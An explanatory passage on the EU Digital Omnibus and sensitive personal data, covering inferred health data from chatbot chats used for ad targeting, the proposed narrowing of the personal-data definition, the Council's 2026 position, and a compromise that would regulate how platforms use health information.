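*Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that modern discrimination works through inference. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that sees from a worker's phone that he keeps visiting a clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company could keep its conclusion about his health on file and consult it when deciding on promotions.

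There is also a good argument for reading the law narrowly. LexBlog, commenting on the OT ruling, said it was unclear where to draw the line, and gave donations to a charity or political party as an example of data that could now be sensitive. Chatbots make the problem worse because ChatGPT can't suggest low-potassium recipes without processing the request for them. If that request is health data, the ban covers the answer as well as the ad, and the law, read literally, would require explicit consent before an assistant could suggest the recipes. A rule that broad encourages companies to ignore it or to ask for blanket consent, which people click through.

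The Commission dropped the "directly reveals" test from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025 but kept a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems by accident. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports the exception for data that appear incidentally in training. EDRi (2026) warns that the changes would weaken protection for both stated and inferred facts. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer scope, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, which describe the exception as covering the operation of AI systems as well as their development. A platform could therefore argue that the exception covers a model that chooses ads from chats, because the model encounters sensitive facts only incidentally while operating.

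The proposal would also have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information about a person wouldn't be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify them. According to noyb, the gay dating app Grindr passed advertising identifiers to more than 4,000 recipients, each of which learned that the person with a given identifier used Grindr. Under the narrower definition, a recipient without names could have claimed that it held no personal data. An analytics firm that received "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" with a random number could have made the same claim.

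EU governments rejected that change in their common position of 21 October 2026, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), they also want to let websites set cookies for audience measurement without consent. Some audience measurement tools receive chat titles, so this could make it harder for users to refuse leaks from chat pages. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

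The American state laws suggest a compromise, which is to regulate how a platform uses health information. ChatGPT could still use a kidney patient's potassium limit to suggest recipes, because it needs the limit to answer. The rule would restrict using the disease to target a meal company's ad, because the company can sell dinners without it. However, an ad system that learns from clicks can exploit a disease without ever recording it, so the platform could truthfully deny using it. Regulators could close that gap by treating a measured effect as use. If accounts whose chats resemble those of kidney patients see the ad ten times as often as otherwise identical accounts, the platform would have to explain why, regardless of how it labels them. Regulators would still have to choose the ratio at which this duty begins, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below it.
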